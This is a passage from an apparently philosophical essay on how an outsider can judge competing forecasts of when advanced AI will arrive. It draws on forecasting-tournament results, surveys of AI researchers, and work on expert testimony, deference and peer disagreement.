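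This is good evidence that, in the past, being an AI expert did not make someone good at predicting when AI would arrive. It is weaker evidence about current forecasts. Most of the 95 predictions were informal remarks that often didn't clearly define the milestone, and people who make bold public predictions are not a random sample of their field. Simon gave a deadline, whereas most forecasters now spread their credence over many years.

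Long-range forecasts on other subjects are rarely tested because someone has to record them and then wait years. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored experts' predictions since the 1980s, kept some from 1988 and 1997. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he and his colleagues checked their accuracy after 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range. So expertise can help with forecasts 25 years ahead on some questions. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and few people would say that AI changes slowly.

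The best-documented forecasts of AI progress come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar describes its design in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other sources of catastrophe. The superforecasters had been selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments on mostly short-range questions. Over four months, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

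By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions concerned AI performance in mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

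On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But better language models helped with all four tasks, so the superforecasters may have made one mistake that showed up four times. In that case the evidence is closer to the two- to fourfold advantage on a single question. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

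The institute found that both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, so they do not simply expect too little of technology. In 2024, devices that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

Forecasters in an earlier contest had made the same kind of error about AI. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the contest's first-year results were far into the upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. They had expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, by June 2022, but it solved about 50%.

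People who expect advanced AI soon have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, the every-task milestone from Grace and colleagues' survey, by 2030. As a group, the respondents predicted two of the five benchmark results almost exactly, overestimated one and underestimated two. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, a little over half the actual figure. Cotra, whose compute projections Dung borrowed, came third.

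*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 early the next year. They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. They were grading their own work, but a bias in their own favour would have raised the 65% figure.

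The table gives the main resolved forecasts about AI.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3%, 21.4% | Reached | Too slow |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2%, 25% | Reached | Too slow |
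| The score AI reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1%, 43.5% | Reached | Too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks), 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
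| Revenue of three AI companies, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Measurable predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* | The scenario's pace | About 65% of it | Too fast |

The percentages in the first four rows are the probabilities that the 2022 tournament's two groups assigned to the actual outcomes. In the 2025 benchmark rows, the percentages are scores, except for RE-Bench, which uses a scale where 1 is the level of human experts.

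A novice cannot correct for these errors by moving every date in the same direction. The tournament's forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2022, and *AI 2027* overestimated it in 2025. The participants in AI Digest's survey expected advanced AI sooner than most researchers do, yet still underestimated AI revenue.

### What a short-range record shows about the arrival date

If a forecaster has predicted benchmark scores well for several years, her record is good evidence that she can judge how fast measured abilities will improve. But her date for advanced AI also depends on how much ability the benchmarks leave out, and her record is little evidence that she judges that well. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that advanced AI is decades away, and Lifland expects it much sooner. They differ mainly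 over whether benchmarks are a good guide to progress towards it. Two such people could predict the same benchmark scores for the next five years, and the actual scores would not show whose date for advanced AI was better.

The survey results fit this account. Epoch AI found that participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The comparison covers only one year, and it includes few people who think the milestone is far away, since 90% of the participants expected it by 2040. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, though this doesn't strictly apply to beliefs about dates.

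The institute also compared the tournament's participants with members of the public and with simple rules. The public did far worse than the participants. But individual participants failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still didn't beat the trend rule. Goldman's novice infers from a good record that the expert has a special way of knowing, and she has less reason to infer this if extending a trend would have done as well. But the trend rule can't replace forecasters on the question of when advanced AI will arrive, because someone has to decide which trend to extend and what level counts as advanced AI.

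The same people's long-range answers are another reason for doubt. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely it was that world output would exceed its previous annual record by more than 15% in some year. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100. The AI specialists gave 15% and 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second number can't coherently be lower. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves for the medians to fall in this order. The first question used the label "transformative AI" and the second did not, which may have changed what people thought about, but a label would less easily sway someone with settled knowledge of the subject.

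Participants could not learn from the tournament how to do better on such questions, either. For long-range forecasts it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, even when the outcome may not be known until 2100. But the feedback comes from other forecasters, and Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires feedback from the outcome itself.

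A defender of the forecasters could reply that a record on related questions still has some value. In Tetlock's study, forecasts stayed accurate for longer on the subject where specialists had an advantage in short-range forecasts, and AI experts had an advantage over superforecasters on AI. The experts' median date for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2046, while the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts' advantage is a reason to give their date somewhat more weight, but a modest one, because only nine AI specialists gave a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting.

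Some people are experts on the evidence about AI progress, and some have shown that they can predict that progress a year or so ahead. Nobody has shown that they can predict when advanced AI will arrive. Some people may have that ability anyway, since expertise doesn't depend on recognition, but a philosopher could not identify them by their track record. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One of them is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%.

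### When forecasters keep moving their dates

Timeline forecasts have changed a lot in a few years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047, and the equivalent year for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Cotra's median moved from about 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. Changes this large can make it seem that the forecasters never knew anything about the question.

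Changing one's mind can also be a mark of competence. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of view sometimes gives her testimony more weight, provided the change seems to respond to evidence and there is no sign of bias. He thinks the physicist Richard Muller, who came to accept that the climate was warming after doubting it, is probably such a case. He is more doubtful about the astronomer Avi Loeb, who has suggested that a piece of an alien spacecraft may be in the solar system. Loeb risked his reputation by saying so, which may indicate that he had good evidence, but the attention he received could also explain why he said it.

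The change in the researchers' date between 2022 and 2023 looks like a response to evidence. A 2016 survey had given 2061, so the date had hardly moved in six years. It then moved 13 years in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is less clear how much the change adds to a novice's evidence, because she also knows about ChatGPT and mainly learns from the new date how people who understand the technology reacted to it. If they lack expertise on the arrival date, their reaction may be too strong or too weak.

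Probability theory gives the novice a more exact test. A rational forecaster's credence will change as she learns more, but she can't expect it to be higher next year than it is now, because she would then already have reason to raise it. So if a novice can tell that the next survey will probably give an earlier date, the current survey's date doesn't reflect everything she knows, and she shouldn't adopt it as it stands. One large revision isn't enough for her to predict the next survey's direction, but a long series of revisions in the same direction, each about as large as the last, might be.

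The test applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, and it can mislead when applied to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance each year that advanced AI will arrive, given that it hasn't yet. Her median is always about thirteen and a half years away. If five years pass without it and she learns nothing else, her median date will move five years later. She could have predicted this shift, and it doesn't mean she made a mistake. Forecasts that always put AI twenty years away are therefore not proof of irrationality. But someone who gives an even chance of arrival within twenty years, and keeps doing so for sixty, has assigned only a one-in-eight chance to three such periods passing without it. At some point she should wonder whether her estimate was too high.

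Forecasters can also raise and lower their credences too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, shows how much movement to expect. If a rational forecaster starts with a credence p, the squares of her later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is settled. For someone who starts at 0.5, this is 0.25. If she moves back and forth between 0.5 and 0.7, each move adds 0.04, so seven moves exceed the expected total even before the question is settled. A single forecaster can exceed it by bad luck, but if most forecasters in a field do, they are probably overreacting to news.

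Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved to earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, drafted mainly by language models under the direction of researchers at RAND, argues that this is stronger evidence because the methods are independent. They are less independent than the paper suggests, since the people who use them saw the same systems released and read one another's forecasts. The shift is good evidence that AI progressed faster than these forecasters had expected. It supports an earlier date than they used to give, but doesn't show that their current date is right.

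### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some forecasts about AI deserve no weight in public decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can use the frequency of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike partly from physical theory. Without either method, people can only report a subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no suitable class of past cases and no established theory, so the published probabilities are subjective judgements, and nobody has shown that anyone is good at making them.

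They add that the usual ways of scoring forecasters can't measure skill at estimating tiny risks, because exaggerating such a risk barely lowers a forecaster's score. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. Their political objection is that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they can reasonably accept, and they don't think an untested guess meets that standard.

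Some of this also applies to arrival dates. Advanced AI has not arrived before either, and forecasters disagree about which past technologies resemble it. The worry about who becomes a forecaster applies directly, since people who expect advanced AI soon have more reason to spend time predicting when it will arrive.

Other parts apply less well. Forecasters of AI progress have many past cases to learn from, even if none of them is the arrival of advanced AI, and regularities such as the scaling laws provide a little theory. The scoring problem is also much smaller. Under a standard scoring rule, the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. A forecaster who says 1% when the right figure is 0.01% loses about 0.0001, while one who says 50% when she should have said 20% loses 0.09, roughly 900 times as much. Most disputes about arrival by mid-century are of the second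 kind, so a moderate number of similar questions with known outcomes would expose a bad forecaster, if that many existed. The political objection applies to a philosopher only if she recommends that a government act on her conclusion.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that nobody can avoid relying on a probability. A government that ignores a risk because the estimates are poor is acting as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that many policies make sense over a wide range of probabilities, so a government need not settle on a single estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives similar advice, comparing AI with military contingencies, which planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely they are. But this does not help Carlsmith, who multiplies the probabilities of his premises and so needs a number for the first.

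Another reply is that unreliable forecasts don't favour late dates. If the surveyed researchers know nothing about when advanced AI will arrive, we lose a reason to expect it around 2047 but gain no reason to expect it in 2147. In 2022, skilled forecasters gave AI about a one in forty chance of winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and they were wrong because AI progressed faster than they expected. Dung likewise says that the difficulty of prediction counts against confidence on either side. His premise gives advanced AI until 2100 to arrive, and a philosopher who rejects it because forecasters are unreliable still has to say how likely she thinks arrival by then is, and why.

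## How can an outsider tell which forecaster to trust?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from the late 2020s into the next century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from both groups in April and May 2026. The research group AI Impacts produced Grace and colleagues' survey, and the AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*. The Metaculus dates come from the website's list of questions in July 2026.

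| Group | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | High-level machine intelligence: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2023 | 2047 |
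| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Full automation of labor: every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | 2032 |
| AI Futures authors | Superintelligence, in the *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | End of 2027 (a scenario date, not a median) |

Only the institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their answers differ by just three years. The two Metaculus questions had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so the gap between their dates probably reflects the milestones more than the forecasters. *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events, and its authors may think arrival by its date is less likely than not. They publish their own estimates separately, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead did in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

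The institute's dates are also conditional. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happens. Someone who holds both views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). A philosopher whose premise gave AGI an even chance by 2050 would overstate the experts' forecast.

The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence is slightly earlier than the institute's date, even though high-level machine intelligence covers physical work, which the institute's definition mostly leaves out. But the researchers considered only feasibility, while the institute's panel had to predict that people would agree the AI existed. The choice of question can matter more than the choice of group. The forum post *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* concludes from earlier surveys that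 the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Two people who quote 2047 and 2103 for AI researchers may both be reporting the profession's views accurately.

Some real disagreement remains after these corrections, such as the one between Lifland and Erdil. Besides track records, Goldman lists four kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, and signs of interest or bias.

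### Judging forecasters by their arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can know whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can find out too. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice also struggles to judge how well they support the conclusion. But a few flaws are exoteric. For example, anyone can see that the researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor fit together badly.

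A novice can also look at how a dispute goes. Suppose that whenever one forecaster offers evidence, her opponent has a rebuttal, and that she never rebuts his. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation may be that the opponent knows more. Goldman thinks this is a real though inconclusive sign of expertise. He puts much less weight on quick and fluent answers, since a well-coached witness can give those.

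Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, doubts that a novice can distinguish real answers from merely confident replies. A good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even those the expert can't answer, and a listener who doesn't understand the content can't tell the difference. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

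Another difficulty is that some forecasters of advanced AI reveal far more of their reasoning than others. *AI 2027* and Cotra's forecast both set out detailed assumptions, which gave critics plenty to attack. A survey average comes with no argument, and neither does a confident remark that advanced AI is a long way off. A novice who counted unanswered objections would penalise forecasters for being explicit. She would do better to pick one point on which both sides have written at length, such as whether benchmarks are a good guide to progress, and check whether each side has answered the other's main reason. Written exchanges reward fluency less than live ones do, but she may still learn only which side had more time to write.

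### When a second opinion adds nothing

Even if most forecasters expect advanced AI by 2050, siding with them can be a mistake, on Goldman's view. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, the agreement of a thousand followers gives her no further reason to accept it.

He supports this with a proof in probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis, such as that high-level machine intelligence will be feasible by 2047, and let X and Y be two people who believe H. Pr(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The strength of X's opinion as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false:

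Pr(X believes H | H) ÷ Pr(X believes H | not-H)

The ratio for both opinions together is this ratio multiplied by another:

Pr(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ Pr(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H)

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the second expression are 1, so their ratio is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is just as likely to agree when H is false as when it is true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

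Suppose a novice starts with a credence of 0.2 in H, which is odds of 1 to 4, and X's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, a credence of 0.43. If Y merely reflects X, her credence should stay at 0.43. If she wrongly treats Y as an independent source of the same strength, she will multiply by 3 again and reach 0.69. If she makes the same mistake with ten people who all repeat one opinion, she will end up above 0.9999.

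Y's agreement with X is further evidence for H if he is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false. If he is 1.5 times as likely, his agreement raises the novice's credence from 0.43 to 0.53. His opinion counts in full when the two are conditionally independent, which means that only the truth of the matter explains their agreement, not copying or a shared source. Goldman describes two ways Y could provide further evidence. He might reach his opinion by a separate route, as when two scientists run different experiments. Or he might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and find that they fail.

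The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent of one another until she has evidence against it. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field often influence one another or learn from the same third person. He concludes that a smaller group can deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew roughly how each group forms its beliefs still shouldn't side with the creationists.

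Wright criticises an argument by Dellsén for equating thinking for oneself with independence in this probabilistic sense. In Wright's view, a group is less likely to accept an error when its members examine a claim from a wider range of critical viewpoints. Several modellers might each build their own model but all extrapolate from the same benchmark scores. If those scores exaggerate progress, every model will give too early a date.

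This limits how much their agreement can show. Suppose the shared record has a 0.6 probability of pointing to arrival by 2047 if advanced AI will arrive by then, and a 0.2 probability if it won't. Suppose also that each modeller independently misreads the record 10% of the time. A novice with a credence of 0.2 should move to 0.36 when one modeller predicts arrival by 2047, and to 0.42 when two do. She should never go above 0.43, however many agree, because their agreement is only evidence of what the record indicates. If she treated two modellers as though they had used separate records, she would move to 0.55.

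### Whom do people defer to on AI timelines?

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that this kind of double counting was common among people who discuss AI risk. He thought few of them had formed their own view of when advanced AI would arrive, yet they moved towards one another's dates as if everyone had. All their knowledge on the subject might come from the same ten or so people, which would make them overconfident.

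That month he surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong about whom they relied on, and 91 answered. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports that each respondent could name the three people or sources they deferred to most. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own independent impression, each named at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

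Clarke also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors model in one cluster, named after Open Philanthropy. A philosopher who cites Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano therefore has fewer than three independent sources. If each opinion had a likelihood ratio of 3, three independent opinions would raise a credence of 0.2 to 0.87, but if two of them merely repeated the third, the credence would rise only to 0.43. The right figure is probably in between, because forecasters can share assumptions without copying each other's conclusions.

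The survey can't establish how dependent the forecasters are. Its respondents were volunteers from two websites, and Clarke doubts that they represent even the users of those sites. They didn't say how much weight they gave to each person they deferred to, and they may have drawn the line between deferring and thinking for oneself in different places. Some may have claimed an independent view because it sounds impressive. Others named someone outside the main clusters who may rely on Cotra, in which case the survey understates the dependence. However, Clarke found more variety in the answers than he had expected. The survey also provides little evidence about whom the thousands of researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues defer to.

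Forecasters sometimes say how much their estimates depend on other people's. In *Broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor gives full automation of AI research and development a 50% chance within five years, and says that deferring to other experts doesn't lengthen this estimate much. Other things being equal, that forecast adds more to a novice's evidence than one made by averaging everyone else's dates. But a forecaster who ignores other people's opinions may still depend on their data.

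### Can a mere follower add evidence?

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, thinks people who depend entirely on one another can sometimes add to one another's testimony. (He is not C. A. J. Coady, who criticised Hume's account of testimony.) Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection to Goldman with a weather forecaster. Her followers may know nothing about the weather, but if they know her record they may be good judges of weather forecasters. When sensible people choose to rely on her, a novice gains a reason to trust her more. According to Coady, Goldman overlooks this because he assumes without justification that the relevant probabilities stay the same when the novice learns about the followers.

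For example, suppose a novice has a credence of 0.2 in H and thinks there is an even chance that X is a reliable forecaster. A reliable forecaster would assert H with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. An unreliable one would assert it half the time whether or not it is true. When X asserts H, the novice's credence should rise to 0.37. Now suppose Y knows nothing about AI but is good at judging forecasters. He follows X with probability 0.8 if X is reliable and 0.2 if X is not. When the novice learns that Y follows X, her credence in H should rise to 0.53.

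This example does not refute Goldman's proof, because Y is not a non-discriminating reflector. If X has asserted H and H is false, X is probably unreliable, and Y would probably not be following her. So Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true. But Coady is right that someone can accept everything an expert says and still give a novice useful evidence about the expert.

Y's decision to follow X counts as evidence about X only once. If the novice already knew about the decision, she learns nothing more each time Y repeats what X says. Another follower adds evidence if he has assessed X for himself, but not if he follows X only because Y does. Clarke's respondents named the people they defer to without saying why, so we can't tell how many had assessed Cotra's work and how many relied on other people's respect for it.

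Coady himself sees some truth in Goldman's principle, and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. Once a few have made the same choice, it can be rational for the next person to copy them even if her own evidence points the other way, and everyone after her is in the same position. Observers can then no longer learn anything about the later choosers' evidence from their choices. A prominent early forecast of when advanced AI will arrive could start a cascade if later forecasters see it before they give their own dates. Coady still gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

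### What credentials certify

Goldman treats ratings and credentials as another form of agreement among experts. A university awards a doctorate when established researchers are satisfied that the candidate has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A novice therefore learns little from a credential if she doubts that the field's methods work for her question. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can do research on AI systems, but earning one doesn't require predicting the field's future. Clarke was glad that few of his respondents deferred to the surveys of AI researchers. He pointed out that forecasting AGI isn't the researchers' job and that they probably don't practise it.

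Superforecasters earned their credential through accurate predictions, but mostly on short-range questions. Guerrero warns about people who present a credential in one subject as evidence of expertise in another, when outsiders can't easily tell the two subjects apart. AI researchers and superforecasters can both mislead novices this way without intending to.

Experts also disagree about which forecasters to trust. A reader of Clarke's results noted that the research group Epoch gave more weight than his respondents did to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and less to Cotra. To decide between these ratings, a novice would need to know who is good at rating forecasters. Popular reputation can't settle this either. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) argues against the proposal that people have expert authority only if the public regards them as experts. On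 his view, reaching millions of readers with a scenario doesn't give a forecaster any authority.

### Interests on every side

Goldman thinks a novice who has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, and no such evidence about a rival expert, should trust the rival more. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice will have trouble noticing it and corroboration from other experts in the field is then weaker evidence.

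Guerrero studies what he calls strategic expertise contexts, where both sides know that the expert knows more, and the expert's interests differ enough from the novice's to give the novice some reason for caution. Patients are in this position with doctors, and voters with politicians. He argues that a novice in this position has no default right to accept what she is told, so Burge's principle does not help her. She has to ask whether the person is an expert, whether a rival is a better one, whether the person is sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be accurate. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

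Almost everyone who forecasts advanced AI has some stake in the answer. Staff at AI laboratories may hold shares, and predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon can help their employer attract money and recruits. They might prefer a later date if they feared that an early one would bring regulation. Safety advocates can find it easier to raise funds and get attention when the danger seems close, and many chose their careers because they already thought it was close. Sceptics may have a reputation for criticising hype, readers who expect it, or years of work invested in a rival approach to AI. Each group can point to the others' motives, but none of these motives shows that a particular forecast is wrong.

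Guerrero thinks that disclosing interests helps little in such cases, because the novice already knows that everyone has them. But the novice can still learn something from the direction of an interest. Suppose the probability that a laboratory employee predicts advanced AI by 2035 is 0.9 if it will arrive by then, and 0.6 if it won't. Her prediction then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and should raise the novice's credence from 0.2 to about 0.27. If she instead predicts that it won't arrive by 2035, the same credence should fall to about 0.06. Erdil's late date, for example, isn't what one would expect from the co-founder of an AI company. Similarly, a well-known sceptic who starts to expect advanced AI soon deserves more attention than one who repeats that it is far away.

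For the same reason, agreement is stronger evidence when it is between people whose interests conflict. Guerrero says that a consensus helps to rule out self-interest only if the experts don't all have the same incentives. Agreement between laboratory staff and safety advocates on an early date only partly meets this condition, since both groups may benefit from predicting one.

A novice can also check what Guerrero calls epistemic integrity. Bad signs include misrepresenting opponents, withholding data and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Lifland and Kokotajlo did well by this standard when they published a grading of *AI 2027* in which progress fell short of their scenario. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong about when advanced AI will arrive.

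Another remedy is to give the expert a stake in being right. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. Guerrero recounts that the officials who had to prepare China Southern Airlines for the change were on one of its flights at midnight. This works when outsiders can easily observe the result and the expert bears the consequences. A forecaster can stake money or reputation on a prediction of next year's benchmark scores, but a stake in what happens by 2047 may not make anyone more careful today.

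### Should novices stop trying to pick a winner?

Levy accepts that Goldman's signs correlate with reliability and that people use them, but he argues that novices can't use them to settle a dispute that has persisted, because by then both sides can display them. Climate contrarians, for example, could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and they accuse mainstream scientists of groupthink and of chasing grants. Levy argues that if people could easily tell from one of the signs who was right, they would already have done so and the dispute would be over.

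Levy especially doubts that novices can judge whether experts are independent of one another. Scientists have to rely on each other's work. A biologist, for example, may reject a hypothesis because it conflicts with evolutionary theory, even if she has no special expertise in that theory. The appropriate amount of dependence varies between fields and even within them, so it takes a specialist to recognise when there is too much. Levy compares novices who try to judge this with epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgement on questions outside their own field. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and novices have even less relevant knowledge.

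According to Levy, people who use Goldman's signs are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people who hold their degrees. This works well only if the original trust was well placed, and checking more credentials won't correct it if it wasn't. Clarke's results fit this description, since his respondents mostly deferred to themselves and to prominent people in their own community. A computer scientist who trusts her profession might accept the survey of AI researchers just as quickly, and she and Clarke's respondents could all say that they had looked for signs of expertise.

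Levy's argument is strong against a philosopher who claims to have worked out that Lifland is right and Erdil is wrong, but weaker against more modest uses of the evidence. A philosopher needs no training in AI to see that two of her sources rely on the same model, that a forecast date is conditional, or that a group has contradicted itself. Levy could reply that she may know two sources are connected without knowing how much to discount them. He would be right, but she can still work out the limits. In the earlier example, two sources raised a credence of 0.2 to 0.43 if one merely reflected the other, and to 0.69 if they were independent. If she can't tell how far one depends on the other, she can try both figures in her argument and see whether the conclusion changes.

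Levy would rather improve the signs than train novices to read them. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the people they bought from, governments and trade associations found other ways to vouch for the quality of goods, and he thinks we need something similar for expert opinion. For timeline forecasts, this could mean recording each forecast with its date, an exact definition of the milestone, who paid for it and whose work it relied on. Clarke suggests a modest version of this when he asks people who give a date to say whom they are deferring to. A philosopher can do so in one sentence beside her premise about when advanced AI arrives, and her readers can then see how many separate sources support that premise.

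## What should a philosopher believe while the forecasters disagree?

Even after a philosopher traces where her sources got their opinions and allows for their interests, she may still have several well-informed forecasters who expect advanced AI at very different times. They disagree partly because they define it differently. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often expect very different dates. She can't wait to see who was right, because she needs a credence in her premise now.

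### Disagreement between equals

Most philosophical work on disagreement is about people who are equally good at answering the question. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. Adam Elga defends a general version of this, the equal weight view. He counts someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken about it. As Lackey explains the reasoning, you then have no reason to prefer your own answer, so clinging to it would be irrational.

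Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still matters. If one friend did the sum correctly, the figures on the bill support her answer, and she need not revise her view as much as the friend who made a mistake.

Neither side of this debate tells a novice what to believe about AI. Christensen and Elga advise someone who already has an opinion and disagrees with an equal. The novice has no opinion worth half the weight, and the forecasters who disagree are better placed to judge than she is. She could try to extend Elga's view by weighting each forecaster by how likely he is to be right, but she doesn't know how likely that is. Equal weights are also an estimate, and a lack of evidence that one forecaster is better doesn't by itself justify them. Kelly's view may permit a forecaster who has read the evidence correctly to keep his predicted date, but the novice can't tell which forecaster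 has done so.

She also needs to know whether the forecasters have already followed Elga's advice and given weight to one another's opinions. If they have, she will count some of those opinions twice. The forum contributor who gave full automation of AI research an even chance within five years says he usually states figures close to the ones he would hold without deferring to anyone, so that his readers don't start a chain of deference. Few forecasters explain whether their figures take other people's opinions into account.

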